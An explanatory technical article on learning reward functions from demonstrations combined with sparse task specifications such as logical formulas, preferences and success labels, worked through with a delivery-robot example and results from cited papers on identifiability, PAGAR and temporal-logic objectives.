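# Combining demonstrations with sparse task specifications in reward learning

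## What does it mean to learn a reward from demonstrations and a task specification?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer from human behaviour and feedback what a machine should aim for. Engineers usually train a decision-making agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, by giving it a numerical score to maximise. Writing that score by hand is difficult. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn that an optimiser can exploit a hand-written score in ways the designer never wanted. Researchers can instead record a person doing the task and infer the score from the recording. Because a recording leaves much about the score undetermined, they often add a little explicit information about the task, such as a rule the behaviour must obey or a mark for success.

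### Rewards, policies and a delivery robot

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state (such as where a robot stands and what it carries), the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trajectory recorded from someone doing the task. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and a trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards. (Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which short tasks don't need.) The best policy for a reward function is the one with the highest expected return, and a policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function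 and searches for a good policy.

Take a robot that carries parcels across a room with mud on the floor. Its reward has two terms:

reward = a × deliveries + b × mud cells crossed

The true reward for the robot's owner is a = 1 point per delivery and b = −0.5 points per muddy cell. In the first room, the robot can deliver by a dry route, deliver through one muddy cell, or stay put. Written as (deliveries, muddy cells), these options are (1,0), (1,1) and (0,0), and their true returns are 1, 0.5 and 0. The demonstrator takes the dry route. The learner is given this one demonstration and the fact that reward depends on deliveries and muddy cells, but not the values of a and b.

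A reward is commonly written as a weighted sum of feature counts. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) also uses this form. It assumes the features are known and learns only the weights. That assumption is strong, because a learner with no feature for mud could not represent the owner's reward, however much data it had.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

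Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is good and then computes a policy from that reward. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to drive across a city quickly. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has little guidance at intersections the expert never visited. An IRL method might instead learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which helps on streets that aren't in the data only if the inferred reward is also right there.

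It may well not be, since many rewards fit the same behaviour. As Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, a reward of zero everywhere makes every trajectory optimal. They also wanted to allow for demonstrators who make mistakes. Their answer was a model of how probable each trajectory is. Among all the probability distributions whose average feature counts match the demonstrations, they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to as little else as possible. In an environment without randomness this gives

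P(trajectory) = exp(return of the trajectory) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(return) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and each extra point of return multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Under the owner's true reward, the model gives the dry route a probability of 0.51, the muddy route 0.31 and staying put 0.19. (With random transitions the exact version is generally intractable, and Ziebart and colleagues fall back on an approximation which assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.)

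The demonstrator in this model chooses among whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues compare it with an older model in which the person chooses one action at a time, which can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives one half to the route that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the others, even though all three have the same reward.

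The algorithm learns by finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected counts under the model. At the true weights, the expected counts in the first room are 0.81 deliveries and 0.31 mud cells, while the demonstration contained 1 and 0. The next step therefore raises a and lowers b, moving them away from their true values. With a single demonstration of the best route, this never stops, because the fit keeps improving as a grows and b falls. Practical methods need some way to stop this. Bıyık and colleagues, for instance, cap the overall size of the weights.

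The model predicts well when it is fitted to more varied data. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, describing each route by 22 counts of features such as road type, speed and turns. On held-out trips, the model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The test trips came from the same drivers and the same roads, so the result is limited evidence about whether the recovered costs would hold in another city. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) still describes many current IRL methods as built on the same principle.

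### Five kinds of side information

In *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017) argue that a policy can match the demonstrations and still conflict with an unstated goal, particularly in places the demonstrations don't cover. Their side information was a logical formula, but the term can cover anything the learner is told about the task besides the demonstrations. Five kinds are common.

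- A logical formula is a specification, an explicit statement of what counts as doing the task, written in terms of events and their order. Wen and colleagues give the example (¬obstacle U goal) ∧ F goal, where U means "until" and F means "eventually": reach the goal without running into obstacles.
- A constraint is a condition that behaviour must satisfy whatever reward it earns. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as an expected cost that must stay below a threshold. The delivery robot's owner might allow at most one mud cell per trip on average.
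- A success label is a yes-or-no mark on an attempt or an end state. In *RL Token* (2026), which trains robots to manipulate objects, a human supervisor marks the end of each episode as a success or a failure, and the robot gets a final reward of 1 or 0.
- A preference is a judgement that one trajectory is better than another. The owner watches the robot deliver through the mud, watches it stay put, and picks the delivery.
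- An instruction in words might be "keep out of the mud". *Masked IRL* (2025) gives the reason for adding one: demonstrations show how to perform a task without conveying what matters for it.

These task specifications are all sparse, meaning that they carry few bits and come rarely, or only at the end. A choice between two trajectories provides at most one bit, as Bıyık and colleagues note, and so does a success label. A demonstration of ten steps with four possible actions at each picks out one action sequence from about a million, which amounts to up to 20 bits. A formula or a sentence can hold more than one bit, but a person writes it once for the whole task. These counts are upper limits and don't measure relevance. Much of a demonstration's information may only record which of several equally good paths the person happened to take, so a one-bit preference can still resolve what the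 demonstration left ambiguous.

### Cutting the set of rewards

One way to use a signal is to treat it as a fact that rules out some reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli define a piece of feedback as a statement that the true reward lies in a certain set. The feasible set then contains every reward function consistent with all the feedback.

Suppose the demonstrator chose the best option in the first room. The dry route must then earn at least as much as the muddy one, so a ≥ a + b, which means b ≤ 0. It must also earn at least as much as staying put, so a ≥ 0. These are the only constraints, so if we set a = 1 to fix the unit, b can be zero or any negative number. A value of b = −3 fits the demonstration just as well as the true −0.5. But in a room where every route crosses one mud cell, a robot with b = −3 will stay where it is and never deliver anything. This is an off-task reward, meaning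 that it fits the data but its best policy fails the intended task.

The owner's preference for a muddy delivery over staying put adds the constraint a + b ≥ 0. With a = 1, the mud weight must now lie between −1 and 0, which rules out −3. A reward must satisfy the inequalities from every signal, so the feasible set is the intersection of the sets that each signal allows. New information can therefore shrink the feasible set but never enlarge it.

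The inequalities can also allow for imperfect demonstrators. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward under which a demonstrator's regret, the shortfall from the best return, is at most some declared amount. Each further demonstrator adds another linear inequality. Suppose a second, careless demonstrator delivers through the mud, with a declared regret of at most 0.5. With a = 1, the mud weight b must then be at least −0.5, a lower bound that the perfect demonstration could not provide.

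All of this depends on the declared figure. If it had been 0.3, the inequality would have excluded the true reward, and no later signal could have restored it. The guarantees that Kim and colleagues prove assume that the true reward is not excluded.

### Weighing the rewards by likelihood

The other way is to treat the signal as a choice that a fallible person made, and ask how probable that choice is under each candidate reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put many kinds of feedback into one formula of this sort. A person picks an option c from a set of options C, and

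P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The function ψ, which they call the grounding, translates an option into robot behaviour, so that r can score it. The number β is the rationality coefficient, which says how reliably the person's feedback is assumed to follow the true reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random and the learner finds out nothing. As β grows, the best option becomes more and more certain.

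To apply the formula to a new signal, we need to specify the set of options, C, and what each option means for the robot, ψ. For a preference, C is the two trajectories shown. For a demonstration, C is every trajectory the person could have performed, and with β = 1 the formula becomes the maximum-entropy model above. For an instruction, C is the set of things the person might have said. A sentence has no reward of its own, so ψ maps it to a uniform distribution over the trajectories that comply with it, and their average reward replaces r(ψ(c)). Both the dry and the muddy route comply with "Make the delivery", and their average true reward is 0.75.

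We often have to guess which options a demonstrator was choosing from, because demonstrators don't list the alternatives they had in mind. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

Likelihoods combine by multiplication. The table shows the product for each of the two candidate values of b, with a = 1 and β = 1 for both signals.

| Mud weight | Probability of demonstrating the dry route | Probability of preferring the muddy delivery to staying put | Product |
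| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b = −0.5 (true) | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| b = −3 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The demonstration alone favors the wrong reward, because a heavier penalty for mud increases the dry route's advantage over its alternatives, so a demonstrator with that penalty would choose it more reliably. Adding a single preference reverses this, giving odds of nearly four to one for the true value. Unlike the inequality, the preference doesn't rule out b = −3, so later answers could correct the result if the owner had pressed the wrong button.

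Multiplying in this way assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is fixed. If the owner misjudges the depth of the mud in two videos for the same reason, the learner counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence. The formula does allow a separate β for each signal, but according to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), standard IRL tends to use the same β for all demonstrations. The paper's method gives separate coefficients to the demonstrations people provide after the robot has pointed out something they had neglected.

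The inequalities are a limiting case of the likelihoods. Raising β from 1 to 5 changes the probability of the owner's preference to 0.92 under the true reward and about 0.00005 under b = −3. As β goes to infinity, the second probability goes to zero and the likelihood reduces to the inequality a + b ≥ 0. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this limit to turn both demonstrations and comparisons into linear inequalities on the reward weights. Anyone who cuts the feasible set with a person's answer therefore treats that person as infallible, unless they allow some slack, as Kim and colleagues do.

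A common formula is not yet a working algorithm. The sum in the denominator may run over an enormous number of trajectories, and *MAVRL* (2026) points out that the framework of Jeon and colleagues interprets different kinds of feedback in the same terms but does not by itself provide a scalable way to learn from them together. Some signals also don't have to act through the reward. Lazzati and Metelli's cost threshold limits which policies the robot may use without changing the feasible set, while Wen and colleagues add the probability of satisfying the task specification to the learner's objective.

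## How far do demonstrations alone determine the reward?

Even a learner that knew from unlimited demonstrations exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state couldn't work out the reward, because many rewards produce the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and characterised the set of all rewards that make an observed policy optimal. Some of the ambiguity never affects what a robot does, but the rest can go unnoticed in the environment where the demonstrator worked and then cause a failure in a new one.

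### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

The simplest case of ambiguity is the all-zero reward, which Ziebart and colleagues pointed out makes any demonstrated behavior optimal. Any other constant reward does the same if all trajectories have the same length. The scale of the reward is also ambiguous, because doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

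Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Take γ = 1, and suppose a doorway has a potential of 0.4 and every other place has 0. The delivery robot then gains 0.4 points when it enters the doorway and loses 0.4 when it leaves. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel in the same way, and the additions sum to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) after T steps. If the potential is zero wherever a trajectory ends, only −Φ(first state) remains, and no policy can change that. (A bonus for entering the doorway with no charge for leaving would be a different matter, since the robot could collect it by walking in and out all day.)

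Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that positive scaling and shaping preserve the best policy. They also proved that any other change to the reward may make the resulting policy suboptimal, unless we make further assumptions about the environment.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains when the demonstrator is noisy. Their demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping its choice of actions random. Every reward that explains its policy π then has the form

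f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, the sum runs over s′, and v can be any function of the state. An environment with 100 states and four actions has 400 rewards to find. The four action probabilities in a state sum to one, so the policy supplies three independent numbers per state, or 300 altogether. That leaves 100 free numbers, one per state.

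### Which demonstrators reveal more

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists the changes to a reward that each kind of data cannot reveal, even in unlimited quantity. One such change is redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. The kinds of data include demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator, who takes only the best actions, and from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the best expected return available after that action, and β is the rationality coefficient.

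| What the learner knows perfectly | Changes to the reward that remain invisible |
| --- | --- |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Shaping and redistribution |
| That demonstrator's trajectories | Shaping, redistribution, and any change to transitions that nobody can reach |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The trajectories of an optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states they visit, with the reward elsewhere almost free |

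A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. In the delivery example, the maximum-entropy model with the owner's true weights predicts about 5,065 dry trips, 3,072 muddy trips and 1,863 refusals to move in 10,000 attempts. Dry trips outnumber muddy ones by a factor of 1.65, whose logarithm is 0.5, which gives b = −0.5. They outnumber refusals by a factor of 2.72, which gives a = 1. An optimal demonstrator would take the dry route all 10,000 times, so the recordings after the first would add no information. To learn from mistakes, however, the learner must have the right model of them.

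### When the ambiguity does harm

Skalse and colleagues also give a test for whether the remaining ambiguity matters. The data are good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that would generate the same data give the same result for that purpose. Most of the data sources they study pass when the purpose is to compute an optimal policy for the environment the data came from, but a source that passes can fail if the environment changes.

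The optimal demonstrator's dry route implies only that a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0. Multiplying a and b by the same positive number doesn't change which route is best, so only the direction of the pair (a, b) matters. The directions that satisfy both inequalities span 90 degrees, from one where only deliveries count (b = 0) to one where only mud counts (a = 0). For every direction strictly between these two, the dry route is the single best option in the first room, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the choice of route there.

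In the room where every route crosses one mud cell, delivering earns a + b and staying put earns 0. These are equal when b = −a, at 45 degrees, so delivering is better in half of the range and staying put is better in the other half. The true reward is about 27 degrees from the deliveries-only end, in the half where delivering is better, but no number of dry-route demonstrations can establish that.

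This even split is a share of angles, not a probability. If we instead fix a = 1 and let b run from 0 to −10, the reward favors delivering in only a tenth of the range.

Ng and Russell addressed degeneracy by picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. If both weights must lie between −1 and 1, a rule of this kind picks a = 1 and b = −1, under which the dry route beats both alternatives by one point. In the muddy room, that reward gives delivering and staying put the same score. The rule selects a single reward but adds no evidence about what the owner wants.

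Demonstrations can reveal even less about the reward when outcomes are random. Suppose one tile in the first room is slippery, and a robot that steps on it slides into the mud half the time. The true reward is −0.5 for sliding and 0 for staying dry, which averages −0.25. A reward of 0 for sliding and −0.5 for staying dry has the same average, so both produce the same behaviour. If the owner then fits better tyres and the robot slides only 10% of the time, the tile's average becomes −0.05 under the true reward but −0.45 under the swapped one. Other pairs of rewards that average −0.25 at the original odds could give the tile any value, positive or negative, at the new odds.

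Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. For every state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed, and for any number we choose, some reward fits the original environment perfectly and has that number as its average in the new one. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state. Its construction doesn't work for the delivery robot's reward, which has a single weight for mud.

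Even shaping is safe only under conditions. When a reward depends on the state and action alone, as in the formula of Cao and colleagues, the potential of the next state has to enter as an average over the old transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the terms no longer cancel. (The same dependence can help: Cao and colleagues show that behaviour under two sufficiently different environments or discount factors can fix the reward up to a constant.)

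### Few demonstrations, coincidences and wrong models

So far the learner has had unlimited data and a correct model of the demonstrator, but real learners have neither. The maximum-entropy demonstrator crosses the mud on 31% of trips. If the learner has a recording of only one trip, which crosses the mud, and treats that trip as optimal, it will infer b ≥ 0 and rule out the true reward.

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that learning from a few trajectories can cause a large loss of true reward. Their bound on this loss is weak support for the claim, because the proof establishes only a looser inequality than the one in the proposition, and the looser inequality is uninformative once the data contain three or more recorded steps.

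An irrelevant feature can also coincide with the demonstrated behaviour. If the dry route in the first room follows a blue strip on the floor, a learner that counts blue cells as well as deliveries and mud can explain the demonstration as the result of a reward for blue. It would then follow the strip in a room where the strip runs through mud. Repeating the demonstration in the first room doesn't show whether the demonstrator was avoiding mud or following blue, but an instruction to ignore floor colour could rule out the second explanation.

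A wrong model of the demonstrator is harder to notice. Suppose the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model, except that a phone call interrupts one trip in five and the robot stays put. The recordings now contain 40.5% dry trips, 24.6% muddy trips and 34.9% with no delivery. A learner that doesn't account for the calls fits these frequencies perfectly with a = 0.15 and b = −0.5. It gets the penalty for mud right but underestimates the reward for delivery, because it treats the interruptions as choices not to deliver. In the muddy room a + b is −0.35, so the robot never delivers. More recordings would make the learner more confident in its estimate of a without correcting it.

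Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors of this sort the standard models are robust to. Under their weaker criterion, a model is robust to an error if the learned reward still has the same optimal policies as the true one in the given environment. A learner that assumes optimal demonstrations is not robust to any error, while one that assumes Boltzmann rationality is robust whenever the real demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The interrupted demonstrator here meets that condition, and the learned reward still favours the dry route in the first room, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the muddy room.

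Their stricter requirement is that the learned reward ranks all policies correctly. The Boltzmann model then tolerates only a wrong β. If the learner assumes β = 1 when the truth is 2, it infers weights twice as large, but this change of scale doesn't affect the ranking.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. The learned reward may contain a shaping term for the discount γ₁ that the learner assumed. If the true discount is γ₂, that term splits into a shaping term for γ₂, which cancels, and a leftover of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), which remains in the reward. With discounts of 0.991 and 0.990 and a potential of 1,000 in some state, the leftover adds one point for every visit to that state, as much as a delivery. The demonstrations put no limit on Φ, so the leftover can be arbitrarily large even when the error in the discount is tiny. Errors in the transition probabilities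 have a similar effect through redistribution.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure these errors with a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, rules out a guarantee that the distance is below 0.5. With small errors in the observed policy, the distance can come arbitrarily close to 1. A nearly indifferent demonstrator acts almost the same way under a reward and under its opposite, so a slight error in the recorded action frequencies can flip the sign of the inferred reward.

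These theorems describe worst cases, not how often large errors occur. Skalse and Abate note that narrowing the set of possible rewards might exclude the bad cases, provided the set still contains the true reward. For example, the delivery robot's reward has only two weights, so it can't include a potential of 1,000, although this restriction didn't protect the robot from the phone calls. They also suggest combining IRL with other sources of data.

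### Training against a whole set of rewards

Zhou and Li try to avoid off-task rewards using demonstrations alone. Their method, PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward), trains a policy to do reasonably well under every reward that fits the demonstrations well enough, rather than only under the one that fits best.

They define a task as a ranking of policies together with a set of acceptable ones, each of which ranks at least as high as every unacceptable policy. Write U(π, r) for the expected return of policy π under reward r. A reward is task-aligned if

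U(π, r) > U(π′, r) for every acceptable π and every unacceptable π′

and misaligned otherwise. This asks for more than a best policy that succeeds. Suppose the owner accepts any delivery. In the first room the reward with a = 1 and b = −3 has an acceptable best policy, the dry route, but it is misaligned because it gives a muddy delivery −2 and staying put 0. That wrong ranking is exactly what causes the failure in the muddy room.

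The learner doesn't know which rewards are aligned, so it collects candidates. In the simplest version, the fit of a reward is the return of the demonstrations minus the best return any policy can achieve, and the candidate set R contains every reward whose fit is at least δ. Setting δ = −0.5 admits rewards under which the demonstrator falls up to half a point short, much like the declared regret of Kim and colleagues. At the highest possible δ, only the best-fitting rewards remain, as in ordinary IRL. (Other versions measure fit on a different scale, where δ can be positive.) The policy then solves

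min over π of max over r in R of [ max over π′ of U(π′, r) − U(π, r) ]

The term in square brackets is the regret of π under r. For each policy, we find the candidate reward that makes its regret largest, and we choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

In the muddy room, this rule makes the robot deliver half the time. Take every reward in the 90-degree range, scaled to length one, so that a + b runs from −1 to 1. A robot that delivers with probability p has a regret of 1 − p if only deliveries count and p if only mud counts. The larger of these is smallest at p = 0.5. This result depends on how we scale the candidates. With a = 1 and b between 0 and −3, the robot delivers one time in three. If the learner were also told that the owner prefers a muddy delivery to staying put, that would rule out every candidate with a + b < 0, and the robot would always deliver under the same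 rule.

Solving the problem exactly is impractical with neural networks, so Zhou and Li alternately update two policies and a reward in rounds of four steps. The protagonist is the policy they want to keep, and the antagonist approximates the best policy under the current reward.

1. Run both policies and record their trajectories.
2. Update the antagonist to earn more under the current reward.
3. Update the protagonist to earn more under the same reward, using its own trajectories and, after reweighting, the antagonist's.
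4. Change the reward to widen the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty if the reward's fit to the demonstrations falls below δ, then adjust the weight of the penalty.

The program holds only one reward at a time, so it searches the candidate set without listing every candidate. Direct estimates of the antagonist's lead were too noisy in practice, so the fourth step uses approximate bounds on the lead instead.

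### When the method is guaranteed to work

Zhou and Li's weak-acceptance theorem gives conditions under which the exact minimax policy is acceptable. For an aligned reward r, let M(r) be the best possible return and A(r) the lowest return of any acceptable policy. Let H(r) be the highest return that still works as a dividing line, in the sense that every policy at or above it ranks at least as high in the task as every policy below it. Let g be the smallest value of H(r) − A(r) among the aligned candidates. The conditions are:

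- At least one candidate is aligned, and M(r) − H(r) < g for every aligned candidate.
- K(r) · W − δ is at most M(r) − H(r) for every aligned candidate, and less than g for every misaligned one.

Here W is the distance between the demonstrations and the closest trajectories any policy can produce, and K(r) limits how sharply the reward can differ between similar trajectories.

Together, the conditions ensure that the policy closest to the demonstrations has a regret below g under every candidate. An unacceptable policy earns less than A(r) under any aligned candidate r, so its regret under r is more than g. The minimax policy has the smallest worst-case regret of any policy, so it can't be unacceptable. The theorem doesn't apply in the muddy room, because no policy has a low regret at both ends of the range.

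### What the experiments found

The maze tests used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only the area in front of it. Objects' positions change in every episode, and the score is zero unless the agent reaches its target. Zhou and Li compared PAGAR with GAIL and VAIL, which train a classifier to tell the agent from the demonstrator and derive a reward from the classifier's output, and with IQ-Learn, which doesn't optimise an explicit reward.

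With 10 demonstrations for each of two mazes, the PAGAR versions learned high-scoring policies in fewer environment steps than the baselines. With a single demonstration, PAGAR-VAIL again learned faster than plain VAIL. For the transfer test, Zhou and Li recorded 10 demonstrations in one maze and trained agents in three others with different layouts, where PAGAR outperformed the baselines. They call this zero-shot because there were no demonstrations from the new mazes, though the agents did practise in them. They present all these results as learning curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

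Numerical results are available for offline learning, where the agent can't explore and has to learn from recorded data. The experiments added a PAGAR term to an existing method, RECOIL, and tested it on four simulated walking and running tasks, with four random seeds each.

| Task | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 |
| HalfCheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 |
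| Walker2d | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 |
| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 |

PAGAR improved three of the averages and left one unchanged, but the experiments used only four seeds and the HalfCheetah baseline varied widely. The offline version also adds the PAGAR term with a fixed weight of 0.001 and doesn't enforce the limit δ, so the table provides little evidence about the theorem. The transfer mazes are more relevant because they changed the surroundings but kept the same goal.

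### Choosing δ without knowing the task

Nobody can check the theorem's conditions from demonstrations alone. We could estimate M(r), K(r) and W for a given reward, but A(r), H(r) and the division into aligned and misaligned rewards all depend on which policies are acceptable, which the learner doesn't know. Zhou and Li argue that the first condition is easier to meet when a task simply succeeds or fails, and that it is reasonable to assume the expert's own policy has low regret across the candidates. They acknowledge that the conditions can fail for an arbitrary set of rewards, for example when the set contains both a reward and its negative, because no policy can do well under both.

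A small example in their appendix shows that PAGAR's success can depend on δ. An agent chooses between two actions at the start, and the task is to reach each of two states with a probability of at least 0.5 within five steps. Only policies that choose the second action between 50% and about 66% of the time succeed. Maximum-entropy IRL learns a reward for just one of the two states. The optimal policy under that reward always takes the second action and reaches the other state less than a quarter of the time. PAGAR fails in the same way when δ is near its maximum of about 2.8, but succeeds whenever δ is below 1.1. The demonstrations alone don't determine this threshold, because it depends on the success criterion.

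Zhou and Li propose starting with a small candidate set and adjusting its size, which δ controls, according to how well the trained policy performs. Their maze experiments used δ = 0.8 with VAIL and 1.2 with GAIL. But anyone who adjusts δ until the robot completes the task has to judge which attempts succeeded, and those judgements are success labels.

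## What does a logical formula of the task add?

A logical formula defines success for every possible trajectory before training starts, including trajectories through places that no demonstrator visited. A computer can also check each attempt against the formula, so nobody has to judge attempts by hand. The usual language for these formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists also use to describe how programs behave over time.

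### Writing a task in temporal logic

An LTL formula starts from facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in mud". It combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and operators about time:

- G p ("always p") means that p holds now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually p") means that p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q ("p until q") means that q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

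Suppose the delivery robot must now have its parcel scanned at a desk before taking it to the door. The owner could write

(¬mud U door) ∧ (¬door U desk)

The formula requires the robot to reach the door without touching mud on the way, and to visit the desk before reaching the door. The robot may touch mud after the delivery. The owner could forbid this with G ¬mud, but no finite recording can establish that a robot will never touch mud, since the next step could always break the rule. Wen, Papusha and Topcu therefore use only co-safe formulas in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*. Any trajectory that satisfies a co-safe formula does so after a finite number of steps, and no later step can change that.

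### Turning the formula into memory

Off-the-shelf software can translate a co-safe formula into a finite automaton, which is a set of stages with rules for moving between them. The scanning task needs four stages:

| Current stage | Next stage at the desk | Next stage at the door | Next stage in mud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not scanned | Scanned | Failed | Failed |
| Scanned | Scanned | Delivered | Failed |
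| Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

All other cells leave the stage unchanged.

The learner then combines the automaton with the environment into a model called the product automaton, in which each state is a pair such as (hall, scanned). When the robot moves, the environment determines the next cell as before, and the facts true in that cell determine the next stage. The learner also runs each demonstration through the automaton to label every recorded step with a stage.

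The stage gives the policy a memory of progress, which some tasks require. For example, a robot might start in the middle cell of a corridor, the hall, and have to scan at the desk on the left before going to the door on the right. A correct demonstration goes left to the desk, back to the hall, and right to the door, so it contains one left move and one right move from the hall. A policy that depends only on the cell and copies these frequencies fails half the time, because it goes to the door first. If it went left 90% of the time, it would succeed 90% of the time, but after the scan it would need ten visits to the hall on average before it turned right. A policy that depends on both the cell and the stage goes left from (hall, not scanned) and right from (hall, scanned), and always succeeds.

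### Putting the formula into the objective

Wen and colleagues start from a version of IRL that looks for the feature weights θ under which a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 would be most likely to produce the demonstrations. The formula adds a second term, so that the learner minimises

J(θ) = −log P(demonstrations | θ) − μ · Σ y(s)

where y(s) is the probability of satisfying the formula from starting cell s, the sum runs over all possible starting cells, and μ sets how much the formula counts. Each round of training has three steps.

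1. Compute the policy for the current θ, using the pairs of cell and stage.
2. Compute y for every pair. It is 1 if the task is complete and 0 if completion is no longer possible. For any other pair, it is the average of y over the possible next pairs, weighted by how likely the policy is to reach them.
3. Adjust θ in the direction that lowers J.

The first two steps require the environment's transition probabilities, so the method assumes that the learner knows them.

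### Three cases on a 10-by-10 grid

Wen and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 100 coloured cells. The robot had to visit two green cells in either order and finish at a yellow cell without touching any red ones. The automaton has six stages: neither green cell visited, only the first, only the second, both, success and failure. All the demonstrations started from the same blue cell and completed the task, and none entered the upper right corner.

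The first case used no formula, and the second used the automaton but not the extra term in the objective. The third used both, with μ = 0.01. *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications* (Wen, 2019) gives the learned weights and the success probabilities over all starting cells.

| | No formula | Automaton only | Automaton and objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on repeating a demonstrated move | 8.52 | 9.61 | 10.20 |
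| Weight on reaching the final goal | 4.27 | 2.31 | 1.89 |
| Weight on progress with the green cells | −0.04 | 2.74 | 3.96 |
| Weight on avoiding red cells | −0.82 | −0.01 | 8.19 |
| Weight on saving time | 3.73 | 2.32 | 1.89 |
| Lowest success probability | 0.0000000069 | 0.430 | 0.962 |
| Average success probability | 0.304 | 0.954 | 0.999 |

Without the formula, the learner mostly rewarded repeating demonstrated moves and reaching yellow quickly. It gave almost no weight to the green cells and a slightly negative weight to avoiding red, so the reward marginally favoured red cells. The robot did best in the lower right, where it could join a demonstrated route, and worst in the upper middle, where there were few demonstrations.

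The automaton raised the average success probability from 0.304 to 0.954. It kept track of which green cells the robot had visited and changed two of the features. "Reaching the final goal", for example, now meant completing the whole task instead of just reaching yellow. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. The weight on avoiding red was still close to zero, and the success probability was lowest in the uncovered corner.

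Adding the formula to the objective fixed this by moving the weight on avoiding red from −0.01 to 8.19. With at most 100 starting cells, raising the average success from 0.954 to 0.999 adds at most 4.5 to the sum of probabilities, which increases J by only 0.045 at most when μ = 0.01. If the optimiser found the best weights in both cases, the fit to the demonstrations can't have worsened by more than that. The demonstrations had therefore left the red weight almost undetermined, and the formula selected one of many rewards that fit them about equally well.

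The sweep over μ supports the same conclusion. When Wen and colleagues varied μ from 0.0001 to 0.1, the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations stayed between about 11.5 and 12.1. They describe the average success as very sensitive to μ, but the results in the table suggest that the worst starting cells benefit most from the extra term.

The probability of 0.999 is less impressive than it looks, because the learner optimised that same quantity. It shows that the optimisation worked from cells without demonstrations, but not that the formula captured everything the demonstrator cared about. It also comes from the training grid, so it isn't evidence about new environments.

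### Leaving a clause out

Wen and colleagues also deleted the clause about red cells, retrained, and scored the result with the full formula. Overall performance was only slightly worse. The robot still avoided red from most starting cells, but it did much worse from some cells near obstacles, such as the one in row 7, column 5.
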